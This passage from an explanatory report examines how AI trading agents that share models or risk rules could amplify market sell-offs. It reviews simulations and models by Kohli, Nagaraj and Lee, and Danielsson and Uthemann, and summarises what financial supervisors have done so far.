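| The last three together | −63% |

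Adding providers did almost nothing because different opinions about stocks mostly move money from one stock to another. The whole market falls when agents sell everything at once. In this simulation, risk checks trigger those sales when volatility rises, and all the agents see the same rise, whoever made their model. If one client's agent starts selling when volatility reaches 15 percent and another's at 20 percent, the sales are spread out and both clients still have protection.

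The most effective measure also depended on which trading rule the agents followed. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the targets cut extreme selling by 65 percent, and spreading out trades cut it by 19 percent. When every agent instead sold after a set loss, spreading out trades cut extreme selling by 34 percent, while varying the rules had no clear effect. Combining three measures had no measurable cost to clients.

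The 63 percent is a large share of a fairly small effect, since trades by agents managing 5 percent of the market lowered the index by about 1.4 to 2 percent in an extreme five-day period. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10 percent of the market, they deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without the three measures and by 2.5 points with them, though the second figure is very uncertain. In a replay of 2008, the agents slightly raised the market's lowest point because they had sold early and bought back before the bottom.

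Concentration mattered more when only one provider's model was wrong. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The index fell by up to 1.05 percent when the error affected a provider with 80 percent of clients, and by 0.19 percent when it affected one of ten equal providers. When every provider had the same error, the index fell by about 1.2 to 1.3 percent however clients were divided among them. Spreading clients across providers reduces the damage from a fault in one model, but not from an error that all the models share, such as one caused by a fake headline.

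Kohli also concludes that shared views cause crowding in single stocks, but the simulation gives only weak support for adding providers to reduce it. Among agents that bet heavily on their views, using ten equal providers reduced unusual moves between stocks by about 5 percent, while more personal advice reduced them by 15 percent.

This is one independent researcher's model, and its agents follow simple rules instead of using language models. Its clients do not borrow or short stocks, so it leaves out forced sales like those of 2007. It also omits traders who might sell ahead of the agents or buy from them. The three measures cut extreme selling by 59 to 70 percent across 14 variations of the model, but every variation kept the basic design, in which risk rules cause most of the joint selling. Kohli's finding is therefore more convincing as a warning about shared risk rules than as proof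 that shared models are harmless.

Kohli's results also suggest that supervisors should measure the agents' combined trades, along with market volatility and price impact. Kohli simulated 240 economies with randomly chosen settings and used the first half of each simulation to predict extreme selling in the second. In economies held back for testing, an index based on these three measures explained 56 percent of the variation in extreme selling, while provider concentration explained none. Trading platforms could calculate the combined trades without revealing any client's account, because the index needs only the total.

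### Limiting dependence in advance

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), by contrast, conclude in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that authorities should limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. Both work at the Federal Reserve but are not writing on its behalf. They define the expected harm from a single AI agent as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times how far the damage reaches. If agents share a model, adding more of them leaves part of the risk in place, just as averaging more correlated estimates leaves part of the error. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this part of the risk.

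The proof that monitoring fails applies to harm that cannot be undone, and it assumes that a reviewer cannot stop the harmful action in time. That assumption may hold for a payment that leaves the bank instantly, but it is less clearly true of a fund that spends two days buying an overvalued company, because someone could still stop the purchase halfway. The numbers in the examples are illustrative, so the mathematics doesn't measure how large the shared risk is in any real market.

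The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Kohli's experiment with one faulty provider supports Nagaraj and Lee's advice, because the damage grew with that provider's share of clients. Nagaraj and Lee also accept that using different models is not enough, because agents can move together without a shared model if they rely more on one another's decisions under stress. Limiting any one provider's share is therefore a reasonable defense against a fault in that provider's model, but a poor one against a panic or an error common to all providers.

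Danielsson and Uthemann worry more about speed. In their model, each investor must decide whether to stay in a market or run. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. A crisis happens when the share of investors who run exceeds what the financial system can withstand. They calculate that a run occurs if the system can withstand less than this share leaving:

(c ÷ b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ].

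Here μ is the fraction of investors that are AI, and p is the chance that a human who tries to run gets out in time. AI investors who try to run always get out in time. Suppose c is half of b and p is 0.6. With only human investors, the system is safe if it can withstand the loss of 30 percent of them. If AI replaces half of the investors, the system must withstand the loss of 40 percent of all investors.

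The model shows how faster exits can make a run more likely even if the AI has made no mistake. But it exaggerates the effect when AI is common, because it assumes that every AI investor gets out even if they all try to leave at once, which the sellers of 1987 and 2007 could not do.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make markets calmer from day to day but crises faster and more severe. A central bank that meets to discuss its response may then act too late. They propose emergency lending that starts automatically, under conditions announced in advance. If the central bank has announced that it will step in after a certain fall, AI investors have no reason to adopt strategies that pay off only if prices fall further. But investors who count on this support might borrow more, much as pension funds with portfolio insurance put more money into stocks.

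### What supervisors have done

Most official work on shared AI models is monitoring and advice. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, proposed 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI (FSB, 2026). They cover governance, the management of AI risks and dependence on outside suppliers. A summary by the law firm Orrick (2026) lists concentration in the supply chain among the supplier risks. The FSB said the practices were not an international standard and were not meant to influence which AI technology a firm chose. The final version appeared in October (Lai, 2026).

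A firm could follow all 12 practices and still use the same model as its competitors. Each firm can judge how much it depends on a supplier, but only an authority that sees the whole market can judge how much the firms together depend on that supplier.

Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, warned finance ministers in August about a possible disorderly fall in markets and about the most advanced AI. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the AI warning as one about cyberattacks, a different danger from investors making the same trades. The Bank of England has gone further on joint trading by testing for herding among AI agents. These tests are a form of monitoring and do not limit how many firms may use one model.

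In its October 2024 report on global financial stability, the International Monetary Fund advised regulators to review circuit breakers and margin rules for markets with more AI trading. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members regulate securities markets, described concentration and herding among the risks in its March 2025 consultation report on AI but did not propose rules. Neither body can impose rules on investors.

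Existing binding rules were mostly written for other problems. Exchanges must halt trading at the index thresholds, whatever caused the fall. European investment firms must test trading algorithms before using them, check orders before sending them and monitor trading as it happens. These duties apply to each firm separately, so a hundred firms using the same model could all comply. Since January 2025, European supervisors have also been able to oversee technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on, but mainly to guard against outages and cyberattacks, not against a working model that gives all its users the same bad advice.

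US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new version excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are novel and changing quickly, according to Ren and colleagues. Wang and Saxena note that in June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether the agents' decisions were correlated. The SEC would struggle to answer that question with today's records.
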